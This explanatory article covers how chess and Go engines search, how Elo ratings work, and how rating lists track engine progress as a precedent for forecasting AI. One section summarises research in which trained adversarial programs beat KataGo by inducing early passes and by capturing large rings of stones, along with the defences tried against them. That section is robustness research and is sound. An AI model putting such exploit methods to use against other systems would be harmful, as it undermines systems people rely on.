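# Computer chess and Go ratings as precedents for AI capability trends

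## How chess and Go programs work and how their strength is rated

Computer chess and computer Go are the fields of computing concerned with programs, called engines, that play the two board games. The mathematician Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer to play chess in 1950, and computer Go began with Albert Zobrist's dissertation in 1970. Since the 1980s, enthusiasts have run chess engines against one another in many thousands of games and published a numerical rating of each engine's strength. Few other machine skills have such a long unbroken numerical record, and people who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often treat it as a precedent. Interpreting the record requires knowing roughly how an engine uses its computing power and how wins, draws and losses are converted into a rating.

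### Searching the game tree

Chess and Go have no hidden information and no element of chance, so an engine can in principle work out where any move leads. It does this by searching a game tree, in which the current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each possible reply branches again. Programmers measure the depth of a search in plies, where one ply is a single move by one player.

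The tree grows very fast. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses the example of an imaginary game with ten legal moves at every turn, in which four plies lead to 10,000 positions and six to 1,000,000. Chess has more legal moves, usually between 30 and 40 according to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. At 35 moves a turn, four plies lead to about 1.5 million positions and six to about 1.8 billion. The tree grows even faster in Go. The first stone can go on any of 361 points and the second on any of the remaining 360, so about 130,000 positions can arise after one move each, compared with 400 in chess.

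A chess or Go engine usually cannot search to the end of the game, so it stops earlier and estimates how good each position is, using an evaluation function that turns the position into a number. Classical chess engines measure this in hundredths of a pawn. A knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000, with adjustments for factors such as exposed kings and advanced pawns. The engine scores the positions at the bottom of its search and passes the scores up the tree. A position where the engine is to move takes the highest score among its successors, and one where the opponent is to move takes the lowest, on the assumption that the opponent will find the most damaging reply. This rule, called minimax, picks the move with the best guaranteed outcome, to the extent that the evaluations are accurate.

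An engine can skip much of the tree without changing its answer, using a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose it finds that one move secures a score of 3, then finds that a second move allows a reply that holds the score to 2. It can reject the second move without looking at the opponent's other replies. If the engine tries the best moves first, the number of positions it must evaluate in a search of *d* plies with *m* legal moves per position falls from *m*^*d* to about *m*^(*d*/2). This is equivalent to reducing the number of moves in each position to the square root of *m*, which in chess is about 6 instead of 30 to 40.

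Later engines got this effective number of moves below 2 by taking shortcuts that sometimes make them miss something. They search less deeply after moves that looked poor in an earlier, shallower round, and they abandon a line early if one side stays far ahead even after passing its turn. Regan notes that halving the depth for unpromising moves can keep an engine from finding a forced checkmate until its search has gone twice as deep as the mate itself.

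How much depth a faster computer adds depends on *b*, the effective number of moves searched at each position. Each further ply multiplies the work by *b*, so depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions searched. Searching ten times faster adds about two thirds of a ply when *b* is 35, 1.3 plies when *b* is 6, and 3.3 plies when *b* is 2. Pruning lowers *b* and so increases the depth gained from faster hardware, which is one reason it is hard to credit a gain in strength to either alone.

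### Three families of program

The oldest design combines deep search with a hand-written evaluation, and it dominated computer chess for about six decades. Programmers, often with help from strong players, write a formula for how good a position is, and the machine uses it to evaluate positions many moves ahead. IBM's Deep Blue, the best-known example, ran on 480 specialised chess processors and examined 200 million positions a second.

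The same design did badly at Go. The tree is far wider, and positions are harder to evaluate because all the stones are alike and a group's survival may depend on a fight that lasts dozens of moves. Nobody found a quick formula for evaluating such positions well. Monte Carlo tree search, which was introduced to Go in 2006, doesn't need one. From a given position, the engine plays the game to the end many times with random or nearly random moves, and counts how many of these playouts it wins. As results come in, it expands some parts of its tree more than others. In the common version, at each step down the tree it picks the move with the highest value of *w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*), where *n* is the number of playouts through the move, *w* is the number of those the engine won, *N* is the number of playouts through the position before the move, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours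 moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that have been tried less. When time runs out, the engine plays the move it has tried most often.

Some programs guide their search with neural networks, which replace the formula or the random playouts with learned judgement. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used one network to propose promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and both guided a Monte Carlo tree search. Its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, at chess as well as Go. Thompson and colleagues single it out as an engine that emphasizes judging positions over searching deeply. In 2020, the free chess engine Stockfish kept its deep alpha-beta search but began using a neural network for most of the evaluation. The network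 is small enough to run fast on an ordinary processor, a design known as NNUE.

For engines that use neural networks, computing power has to be counted separately for play and for training. Playing compute is what an engine uses to choose its moves during a game, and training compute is what its makers used beforehand to teach the network. Deep Blue relied almost entirely on playing compute, though makers of classical engines later used a good deal of machine time to tune the weights in their formulas. AlphaGo and AlphaZero also needed a large amount of training compute. Comparisons between machines often count only one of the two. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, but they count only the processors used at the match (and guess at some of them), not the training.

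### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, designed his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, and the world federation, FIDE, took it up at the start of the 1970s. It rests on a single assumption, that the gap between two players' ratings fixes the expected score between them. The expected score is the average number of points per game that a player should take, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. If *D* is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

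expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

When two players have equal ratings, *D* is 0 and the formula gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.56, or 0.64. A lead of 200 points gives 1/1.32, or 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, so the weaker player should score about one point in eleven games. The formula predicts the total score but not the number of wins, draws and losses. A player who scores 76 points in 100 games may have won 76 and lost 24, or won 52 and drawn 48.

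The number 400 is easier to understand through the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use for contests between pairs. Each player has a strength *s*, and player A's expected score against player B is *s*A/(*s*A + *s*B). An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of that strength, plus a constant. A gap of 400 points therefore means a tenfold ratio of strengths, and a gap of 800 points means a hundredfold ratio. The constant can be anything, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. FIDE (2023) describes the scale as arbitrary in its regulations. By convention, a chess master is rated about 2200 and a grandmaster 2500 or more. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014.

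After an event the rating moves towards the result. In the notation of the ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*, the Irish Chess Union's guide to its own system, the rule is

*R* = *R*o + *K* × (*A* − *E*)

where *R*o is the old rating, *A* the actual score, *E* the expected score, and *K* a factor that limits how far one game can shift the number. FIDE sets *K* at 40 for newcomers, at 20 for most players below 2400, and at 10 for anyone who has once reached 2400. Take a player rated 2000 with a *K* of 20 who meets an opponent rated 2200. Her expected score is 0.24. If she wins she gains 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points; a draw brings her about 5, and a loss costs her about 5. A player whose rating is too low will keep beating her expected score, and will climb until the two agree.

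The strength of a fixed version of an engine does not change over time as a person's does, so raters can estimate ratings from all the results at once. For example, the organisers of the TCEC tournament feed every game since their first season into a program called Ordo, which calculates the ratings that best fit the scores. They enter all versions of an engine under one name, so the ratings are better suited to ranking engines than to tracking how each one's strength changed over time.

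Whatever the method, ratings are meaningful only within a rating pool, the set of players whose games against one another determine the ratings. For example, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, even though both cover forms of chess with a shuffled starting position.

### Who keeps the lists

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) maintains the oldest engine rating list in wide use. The list began in the 1980s with dedicated chess computers, which were sold as boards with processors inside. According to an early SSDF FAQ, members tested at home on their own machines, at the tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) drew on 162,991 games by 435 "computers", each a program together with the machine it runs on.

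The machines SSDF uses for testing have changed in steps. *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019) lists six levels of hardware, from a 90 MHz Pentium to an eight-core AMD Ryzen at 3.6 GHz. A rise at the top of the list can therefore come from better software, a better machine, or both. SSDF tested the engine Arasan 23.4 on two of these levels. It rated 3439 on a four-core processor and 3524 on the Ryzen, and the 85-point difference gives an idea of how much hardware affects a rating.

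CCRL, the Computer Chess Rating Lists, dates from 2005 and also depends on a handful of volunteers, but it tries to hold computing power constant. Each tester times a standard program on their own machine and adjusts the clock so that engines on slower computers get more time. Under the original rules, if a machine took 55 seconds to run a benchmark that the reference machine ran in 48, its engines got 46 minutes for 40 moves instead of 40 minutes. The main list now uses the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on an Intel i7-4770k, a desktop processor. CCRL also switches off learning between games, limits prepared openings to 12 moves a side, and advises against pairing engines more than about 400 points apart. These controls make its lists better for measuring software progress, meaning improvement with computing power held fixed. The controls are imperfect because engines that can use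 several processors keep that advantage, and some neural-network engines run on graphics chips, whose speed is poorly measured by a benchmark on an ordinary processor.

TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship, is mainly a competition, but it also publishes ratings. Martin Thoresen founded it in 2010, and the chess news site Chessdom has run it since the seventh season. Engines get long thinking times on the strongest hardware the sponsors will provide. According to Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025), conventional engines now run on two server processors with a total of 512 threads, and engines built on large neural networks run on eight RTX 5090 graphics cards. Stockfish had the highest rating in May 2025, at 3728. New engines start with a provisional rating taken from CCRL, so the two rating pools are loosely connected.

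### Ranks and handicaps in Go

Go had its own ranking system long before anyone applied Elo's formula to it. Beginners start at around 30 kyu, and the number falls to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and amateur ranks then rise to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller differences in strength between ranks.

The difference between two players' amateur Go ranks is roughly the number of extra stones the weaker player needs for an even game. The weaker player takes Black and places these stones on the board before White's first move. A 3 kyu player is four ranks below a 2 dan player and so receives four stones. A program can be ranked the same way. If it wins about half its games against 2 dan players while taking four stones, it plays at about 3 kyu. Early programs needed large handicaps. At the 1998 US Go Congress, The Many Faces of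 Go took 29 stones against Martin Müller, the author of another Go program.

Handicap games can also be used to estimate an Elo rating for a Go program that lacks one. Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's rank from its human opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, then used the European Go Federation's conversion to turn ranks into points. The early part of such a Go curve therefore depends on two inferences that a chess rating list does not need.

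### Landmarks, and why forecasters care about them

By 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program that could play a full game of chess on an IBM 704 mainframe. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Go programs began using Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, and one soon reached 1 dan on a small 9 × 9 board. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of Go. AlphaZero followed in 2017, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020.

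Shannon, one of the founders of the field, thought chess had no practical importance but hoped that work on it would help with problems "of greater significance", in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Many people went on to treat skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Fewer believe that now, and the better reason to study the games is that they allow progress to be measured well. The rules have stayed the same while programmers were free to try any method, and human players provide a standard of comparison that everyone understands. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), which gives the Swedish figures from 1985 to 2023, is part of that site's collection on artificial intelligence. The records can also be used to check expert predictions, some of which have been wrong. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told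 the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat humans at Go, but it happened nineteen years later.

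## What a rating point measures and where it misleads

A lead of 50 Elo points, about a year's progress for chess engines, means an expected score of 0.57 per game. The gap doesn't measure how close either player is to perfect play, and the prediction applies only under the conditions of the games used to calculate the ratings, such as the thinking time and hardware.

The formula also implies that gaps add up. If A leads B by 100 rating points and B leads C by 100, A should score 1.78 points for every point B scores, and B should do the same against C. A should therefore score 1.78 × 1.78, or 3.16, points for each of C's. That is an expected score of 0.76, the figure for a 200-point lead, and it is supposed to hold even if A and C have never met. Rating lists rely heavily on this. The SSDF list of May 2023, for example, averages fewer than two games per possible pairing of its computers.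 Ratings mostly mislead where people assume that gaps add up and nobody has checked.

### Ratings belong to a pool

Because an Elo scale has no fixed zero, the organisers of a rating list have to choose its level. If they want numbers that resemble human ratings, they can use results between some of their engines and rated humans, or copy the level of another list. CCRL copied the level of the SSDF list, as a member of its team explained in *Computer chess progress over the last 20 years!*, a TalkChess forum discussion started by fierz. In 2006 the team matched a selected group of engines to their SSDF ratings. Around the middle of 2012, as the team member remembered it, they took 100 points off every rating because the numbers looked high to some people, although no engine had become weaker.

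An engine rated 3500 may never have played a human rated 2800. Its rating comes from beating other engines, which beat older engines, and so on back to machines weak enough for games against humans to be informative. Measuring the 700-point gap directly with any accuracy would take hundreds of games, because the human's expected score is under 2 points per 100 games. Without that check, errors build up along the chain. If games between engines exaggerated every gap by 10%, an engine truly 1,000 points above the last machine with human opponents would be rated 100 points too high on the human scale.

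A handicap can make such a lopsided pairing informative again. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go engine, two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, Shin had five hours for the deciding game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Before the match, people in the Go world thought even one win would be a success for him. The result suggests a gap of very roughly two stones under those conditions, but three games are too few to be sure, and KataGo would have played better with more time.

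The overall level of a list can also change from one year to the next. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, compared archived copies of several lists. On the one kept by CEGT, another group of volunteer testers, all the top engines dropped by around 200 points at the start of 2012. The 2011 software was still available, so the best available play could not have got worse, and Grace concluded that the testers had probably adjusted their methods. At 50 points a year, an adjustment of that size cancels four years of measured progress. Grace also reports that CCRL's experiments with rating methods probably caused some of the later jumps on its list.

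SSDF's list alone cannot separate software progress from hardware upgrades. Nearly all its progress between 2007 and 2012 came in one jump at the end of 2008. SSDF had just moved some engines to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. A strong new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. CCRL and CEGT did not change their hardware then, but their lists also jumped, so at least part of the rise was software progress.

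Comparing two engines on the same edition of one list avoids the problem of shifting levels, because any shift applies to both. But a long record often requires joining lists. In the forum discussion, fierz did this for 1997 to 2015, adjusting for hardware, and found that software alone had added nearly 750 points. The join between SSDF and CCRL relied on one engine, Rybka 1.2, whose ratings on the two lists differed by 7 points. The CCRL team member found that the engines used in 2006 were, as a group, rated about 100 points lower on CCRL than on SSDF. Linking the lists through that group would have lowered all the older ratings by roughly another 90 points and made the gain larger.

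Another forum member, Joost Buijs, found an error in the opposite direction. The 1997 figure seemed to be missing a 112-point correction for slow hardware, and adding it would shrink the gain. Buijs thought software had contributed 450 points at most. fierz allowed for an error of 100 points either way, which seems fair as far as the joins go. The overall rise is much too large to be an artefact, but a difference of 10 points a year between two such reconstructions means little.

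### Matches between versions of one engine

Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones. In these tests, the engine gained 631 rating points between version 3 (2013) and version 13 (2021). On CCRL's list, where both versions played many different engines, it gained only 379. The blog post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives both figures and concludes that self-testing inflates ratings. A 631-point gap implies an expected score of 97% for the new version against the old one, while a 379-point gap implies 90%. Over the eight years, the self-testing gain averages 79 points a year, well above the long-run chess trend, while the CCRL gain averages 47, which matches the trend.

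The likely explanation is that two versions of an engine evaluate most positions the same way. If the new version searches slightly deeper, it finds nearly everything the old one finds and a little more, and that small advantage can decide game after game. An engine by other programmers has different weaknesses, and some of the improvements will make no difference against it. Developers who keep the changes that score well against the previous version will also keep some that work mainly against that opponent.

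Both figures can be correct because they measure results against different opponents. The CCRL figure is the better guide to general playing strength, although frequent draws between top engines also compress the ratings on such lists. The choice of figure also affects later calculations. The post estimates that eight years of faster hardware added 189 points to the old version's rating, which is 30% of the larger gain and 50% of the smaller.

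Testing against a much older engine has a different problem, which is that the newer engine may win every game, and such a result puts no upper limit on the rating gap. The post describes a 1,000-game match in which Stockfish won every game against Rebel 6.0, a strong program of the 1990s. Their listed ratings were 1,129 points apart, with Rebel's measured on a 90 MHz Pentium. At that gap the formula gives Rebel about 1.5 points in 1,000 games, or three draws. (The post gives a figure of one draw in 2,199 games, which does not follow from the standard formula.) If Rebel averaged three draws per 1,000 games, it would still get none about one time in twenty, so the gap was probably at least 1,100 points or so. Raters can measure a gap that wide only through engines of intermediate strength, which again means assuming that gaps add up.

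### When the best player loses to a bad one

Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player always picks rock, another always paper and a third always scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts an even score even though every pairing is completely one-sided. Strength is not transitive when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of ratings can describe such a loop. Some researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players get better, which suggests the problem might disappear among the strongest players.

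Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a loop that included KataGo. They trained another program, the attacker, which started with a random network and played against a series of fixed, gradually stronger versions of KataGo. The attacker used a form of Monte Carlo tree search that consulted KataGo's own network to predict its replies. It learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not copy it.

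Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the attacker more points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

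They repeated the training against this protected version and produced an attacker that used a different method. It induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, a visit being one pass down the search tree. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour a move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

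The attacker loses to amateurs, although adding up the rating gaps would imply that no amateur has a chance against it. If it and KataGo were alone in a pool, its score of 97.3% would put it about 620 points ahead, and KataGo is far above the best professionals, who are far above ordinary amateurs. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes a convincing win over the attacker by Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice. The attacker was at some disadvantage because it was predicting Wang's moves as if KataGo were playing them, but it clearly doesn't play good Go in general.

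Humans can use the same method. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) describes Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, but that overlooks the expert's wins. Humans also used the method to beat other leading engines, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

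KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The existing attacker almost stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new networks, it won nearly half its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new engine on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that the leading engines share. They judged that engine to be at top-human level with 32,768 visits, based on games against KataGo and against people, including two wins in three games against professionals.

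| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| None | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, network of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
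| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same defence and new attacker | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

None of the defences held against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The win rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers differ from row to row. Most of the new attackers used variations on the ring, which a human who knows the trick can easily counter. The exception was the attacker that won 91% of its games, which got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repetition stopped KataGo from recapturing.

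A rating measures a player's average strength against the opponents in its pool. It doesn't measure worst-case strength, which is how the player does against the opponent best suited to beating it. A high rating doesn't imply that no opponent can beat an engine, because a suitable one may never have joined the pool. People had used KataGo heavily since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did.

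Strength against ordinary opponents and strength against an attacker are related. The attacker won less often as KataGo searched more, and Tseng and colleagues found that their defences made successful attacks harder. But KataGo needed about 2,400 times as much search to cut its losses from 97.3% to 72%, which is far more search than anyone would use in normal play. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be an unusually bad case. The historical ratings still summarise results against ordinary opponents, and the yearly gains are still real, but a superhuman rating is not evidence that no human can win.

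### The choice of scale

Even an accurate rating record can look linear, exponential or flat, depending on the units. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, adding 50 Elo points multiplies Bradley–Terry strength by 10^(50/400), or 1.33. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent by 33% a year, where the odds are the game points it scores for each one it concedes. Its strength doubles about every 2.4 years and grows 100,000-fold in 40 years. The table shows such a program from 16 years before it reaches a fixed opponent's rating to 16 years after.

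| Year | Rating lead | Strength relative to opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| −8 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

In each period the rating rises by the same amount and strength grows tenfold, but the expected score gains 8 percentage points, then 41, then 41 again, then 8. Someone who followed only the scores would report a slow start, a sudden breakthrough and a plateau. Grace makes the general point that progress that is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other.

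Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when this choice changes a conclusion. They compare two developers whose effective computing power, which includes the benefit of better chips and algorithms, grows exponentially at different rates. One has a fixed budget, and the other spends more every year. Let *P*(*C*) be performance with computing power *C*, and suppose that both developers start from *C*₀. After *t* years the gap between them is

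*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀)

where *a* is the yearly growth factor of the poorer developer and *b* the larger factor of the richer one. If *P* never falls as computing power rises, and has an upper bound, the gap must shrink to zero. Performance has to level off at some value, and both developers eventually get there. If *P* has no upper bound, the gap closes only if *P* grows more slowly than log log *C*, an extremely slow rate (the proof also needs a technical condition on how smoothly *P* grows).

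The gap between a richer and a poorer developer eventually closes when measured by expected score against a fixed opponent, because that score can't exceed 1, but the gap in Elo rating widens forever if ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of computing power. For example, suppose each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 points, the richer developer gets such an increase every two years and the poorer one every four, and both start level with the fixed opponent. After 4, 8 and 16 years, the richer developer leads by 200, 400 and 800 rating points, but its lead in expected score is 15, 8 and 1 percentage points.

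This has already happened in computer chess. Fogelson and colleagues observe that any cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so an expensive machine has almost no advantage over the smartphone in games against humans, though it still has one when the two play each other. In the illustration, the richer developer's engine would take 99% of the points in a direct match after 16 years, because the poorer developer's engine is not a fixed opponent.

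It is less certain that strength is unbounded. Fogelson and colleagues say it may be, depending on the game and on whether draws are possible. If an opponent could draw one game in ten even against perfect play, no player could score more than 95% against it or lead it by more than about 510 rating points. They also cite experiments by Andy Jones in which ratings stopped rising as engines received more compute during play, even though the definition of Elo sets no upper limit.

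Whether progress in chess is linear or exponential therefore depends partly on the units. A straight line in Elo is the same curve as steady percentage growth in strength, so both give the same forecast. A straight line fitted to scores or to raw strength gives a different one. Which scale is useful depends on the purpose. For someone who just wants a program that can beat any human, progress ended years ago, while for an entrant in an engine tournament, a 50-point lead is worth the same at 3500 as at 2500. Grace suggests that for predicting whether self-improvement would accelerate, the interesting measure of output is probably the one used for the inputs.

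## Steady improvement: the chess record and the crossing of human level

Writers on AI often call progress in computer chess steady, which on the Elo scale means that the best programs gained about the same number of points each year, whether they played like beginners or better than any human. This is true over decades but not from year to year. The top rating on the Swedish SSDF list rose by an average of 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, but it fell by 11 points in 1991 and rose by 134 in 1999.

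### Published slopes

Three estimates of the yearly gain appear most often.

| Estimate | Period | Data | Elo points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coles | 1960 to the early 1990s | Estimated ratings of the best programs | About 40 |
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | Games against humans until 2006, then the World Computer Chess Championship | 37.6 |
| SSDF year-end leaders | 1985–2007 | Games between programs on home computers | About 50 |

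The first comes from an article by L. Stephen Coles, which Grace dates to 1994. For the second, Thompson and colleagues collected results from chess associations, books and research papers, and switched to games between computers once programs became too strong for human opponents.

Part of the difference arises because Thompson and colleagues fitted a line through many individual programs, not just the best program of each year. A line from 800, the best-known estimate for 1957, to 3529, the rating of the SSDF leader in 2019, rises 44 points a year.

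The measured rate of progress also depends on which machines are counted. SSDF tested computers that people could buy, and its leader at the end of 1985 had a rating of 1827. According to Grace, the best programs had already reached about 2000 by 1980, on much more powerful machines. Starting from 800 in 1957, the best programs on any hardware gained about 52 points a year up to 1980, while a line from the same starting point to the SSDF leader of 1985 rises by only 37 points a year. The slower early progress in some charts may just reflect a switch from laboratory computers to home computers.

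The early ratings are also weak evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) traced the rating of 800 to a chart in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, but could not find his source. Coles's chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, several years before any computer could play a full game. In 1967, MacHack became the first program to enter a tournament, where it drew one game and lost four. Ratings for earlier dates are later estimates of how well a program would have done. An error of 300 points in the 1957 rating would change the slope to 2019 by about 5 points a year, so the data are too imprecise to show whether progress was faster in the 1960s or the 1990s.

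From 1985 the record is much better, but there are fewer independent sources than the number of charts suggests. Our World in Data took its figures up to 2019 by hand from a Chess.com video based on the SSDF list. AI Impacts used another copy of the same list without verifying it, so agreement between these charts shows only that people copied the list accurately.

### The lists up to 2026

At ten-year intervals, the SSDF record is remarkably regular until 2015.

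| End of year | Leading program | Rating | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 1827 | |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | 2306 | 48 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9.0 | 2808 | 50 |
| 2015 | Stockfish 6 | 3334 | 53 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3586 | 32 |

The gains are much less regular over five-year intervals, ranging between 1985 and 2020 from 21 points a year (2010–2015) to 84 (2005–2010). The average also depends on the starting year. The list's leader at the end of 1984 was rated only 1631, and counting from there raises the average up to 2007 from 50 points a year to 57. "About 50 points a year" is a fair summary, but there is little point in debating whether the figure is 47 or 54.

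The last edition of the SSDF list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), ranked Lc0, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, first with a rating of 3586 and Stockfish 16 second with 3582. Stockfish had played only 200 games, and its rating had a margin of error of about 50 points either way, so the 4-point difference doesn't show which engine was stronger.

The leader's rating had risen by only 13 points since the end of 2020. The slowdown was real, but comparing year-end leaders exaggerates it. The top engine's rating is often partly due to luck and tends to fall as the engine plays more games. Lc0 lost 24 points between the last two editions, after playing about 300 more games. Stockfish 10 led the December 2019 list with 3529, as Sandin and Haworth reported, but had only 3502 on the final list. The gain from Stockfish 10 to Lc0 is 84 points, or 21 a year, when both ratings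 come from the final list, compared with 57 points, or 14 a year, when each comes from the year-end list that the engine led.

SSDF had also stopped upgrading its main processor. It used the same eight-core Ryzen from 2017 to the end of the record, although a member of the forum where Sandin posted the list noted that a newer model was about four times faster. Earlier stretches of the record include several hardware upgrades, but the last includes almost none apart from the graphics card SSDF used for Lc0.

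CCRL is still testing engines, and it calculated its blitz list of 16 May 2026 from 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs (CCRL, 2026). The list includes both old and new engines, so one edition is enough to estimate a slope, even if the testers shifted the scale over the years.

| Engine | Year of release | Processors | Rating in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rybka 4.1 | 2011 | 4 | 3212 |
| Houdini 6 | 2017 | 4 | 3520 |
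| Stockfish 17.1 | 2025 | 8 | 3792 |

The first gap averages about 47 points a year and the second about 36. Both rates are probably slightly too high for the best available play on equal hardware, because Rybka was no longer clearly the strongest engine in 2011 and Stockfish had twice as many processors as Houdini. Still, CCRL's figures suggest that chess engines kept improving at a substantial fraction of the old rate after 2017, which would be hard to guess from the last few SSDF lists.

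Stockfish's developers reported that version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 points over version 17, which was about 17 months older. That is at most 32 points a year, measured in matches between versions of one engine, which tend to inflate gains. By September 2026, according to Banks, CCRL's volunteers were starting to test Stockfish 19. Engines with neural networks lead all these recent lists, and draws between them are so common that a given improvement may now add fewer points than it once did.

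### The jump of 2008

The largest irregularity in the SSDF record came in 2008, when the year-end leader's rating rose from 2935 to 3238. AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, meaning single steps above an earlier trend, and measured each by the number of years of earlier progress it equalled. It found none of ten years or more in chess between 1984 and 2018, but it counted 2008 as a discontinuity of four years. The leading rating had risen by an average of 57 points a year since 1984, so the 303-point jump exceeded an ordinary year's gain by 246 points, or 4.3 years of progress.

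Michael Hippke, who has run old and new chess engines on old and new hardware, considers the jump an artefact of one list. This is quite plausible, because SSDF had used the same 1200 MHz Athlon processor since 2001, and its 2008 upgrade added several years of hardware progress to the list at once. The top rating was then flat for the next few years, standing at 3221 at the end of 2012. By the end of 2013, the average gain since 2007 was 51 points a year, close to the old trend.

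But the new machine cannot account for the whole jump, because ratings also rose on the CCRL and CEGT lists, where the hardware had not changed. Grace argues that the machine and the new leader, Deep Rybka 3, each produced a large jump. Subtracting the 120 points that the average program gained from the upgrade leaves 183 of the 303 points, which is close to the jump of about 200 on CEGT's list. On CCRL's list, the two big steps between 2006 and 2008 both came from new versions of Rybka, while Grace could barely see the effect of twelve other changes of leader.

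CEGT's ratings fell by 200 points in 2012, which is awkward for Grace's account because it looks as if the testers were correcting an earlier mistake. Grace considers this possibility and rejects it because three separate lists jumped together in 2008. That seems right, since a mistake by CEGT would not have raised CCRL's ratings.

The hardware upgrade may have added more than 120 points. Grace also quotes rules of thumb from chess forums, which give 60 points for doubling a processor's speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors. SSDF's new machine had twice the speed and four times as many cores, so these rules give 140 points, and the move to a 64-bit operating system added about 30 more. If the upgrade added 170 points in total, Rybka contributed about 130. Rybka therefore plausibly contributed 130 to 180 points, or roughly two to three years of ordinary progress in a single year.

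Hippke is therefore right about perhaps half of the jump. Even that half was a real improvement in what home computers could do, though the list recorded it late. The other half came from a single program and puts chess engines one to two years ahead of their trend, rather than four.

### Forecasts from the line

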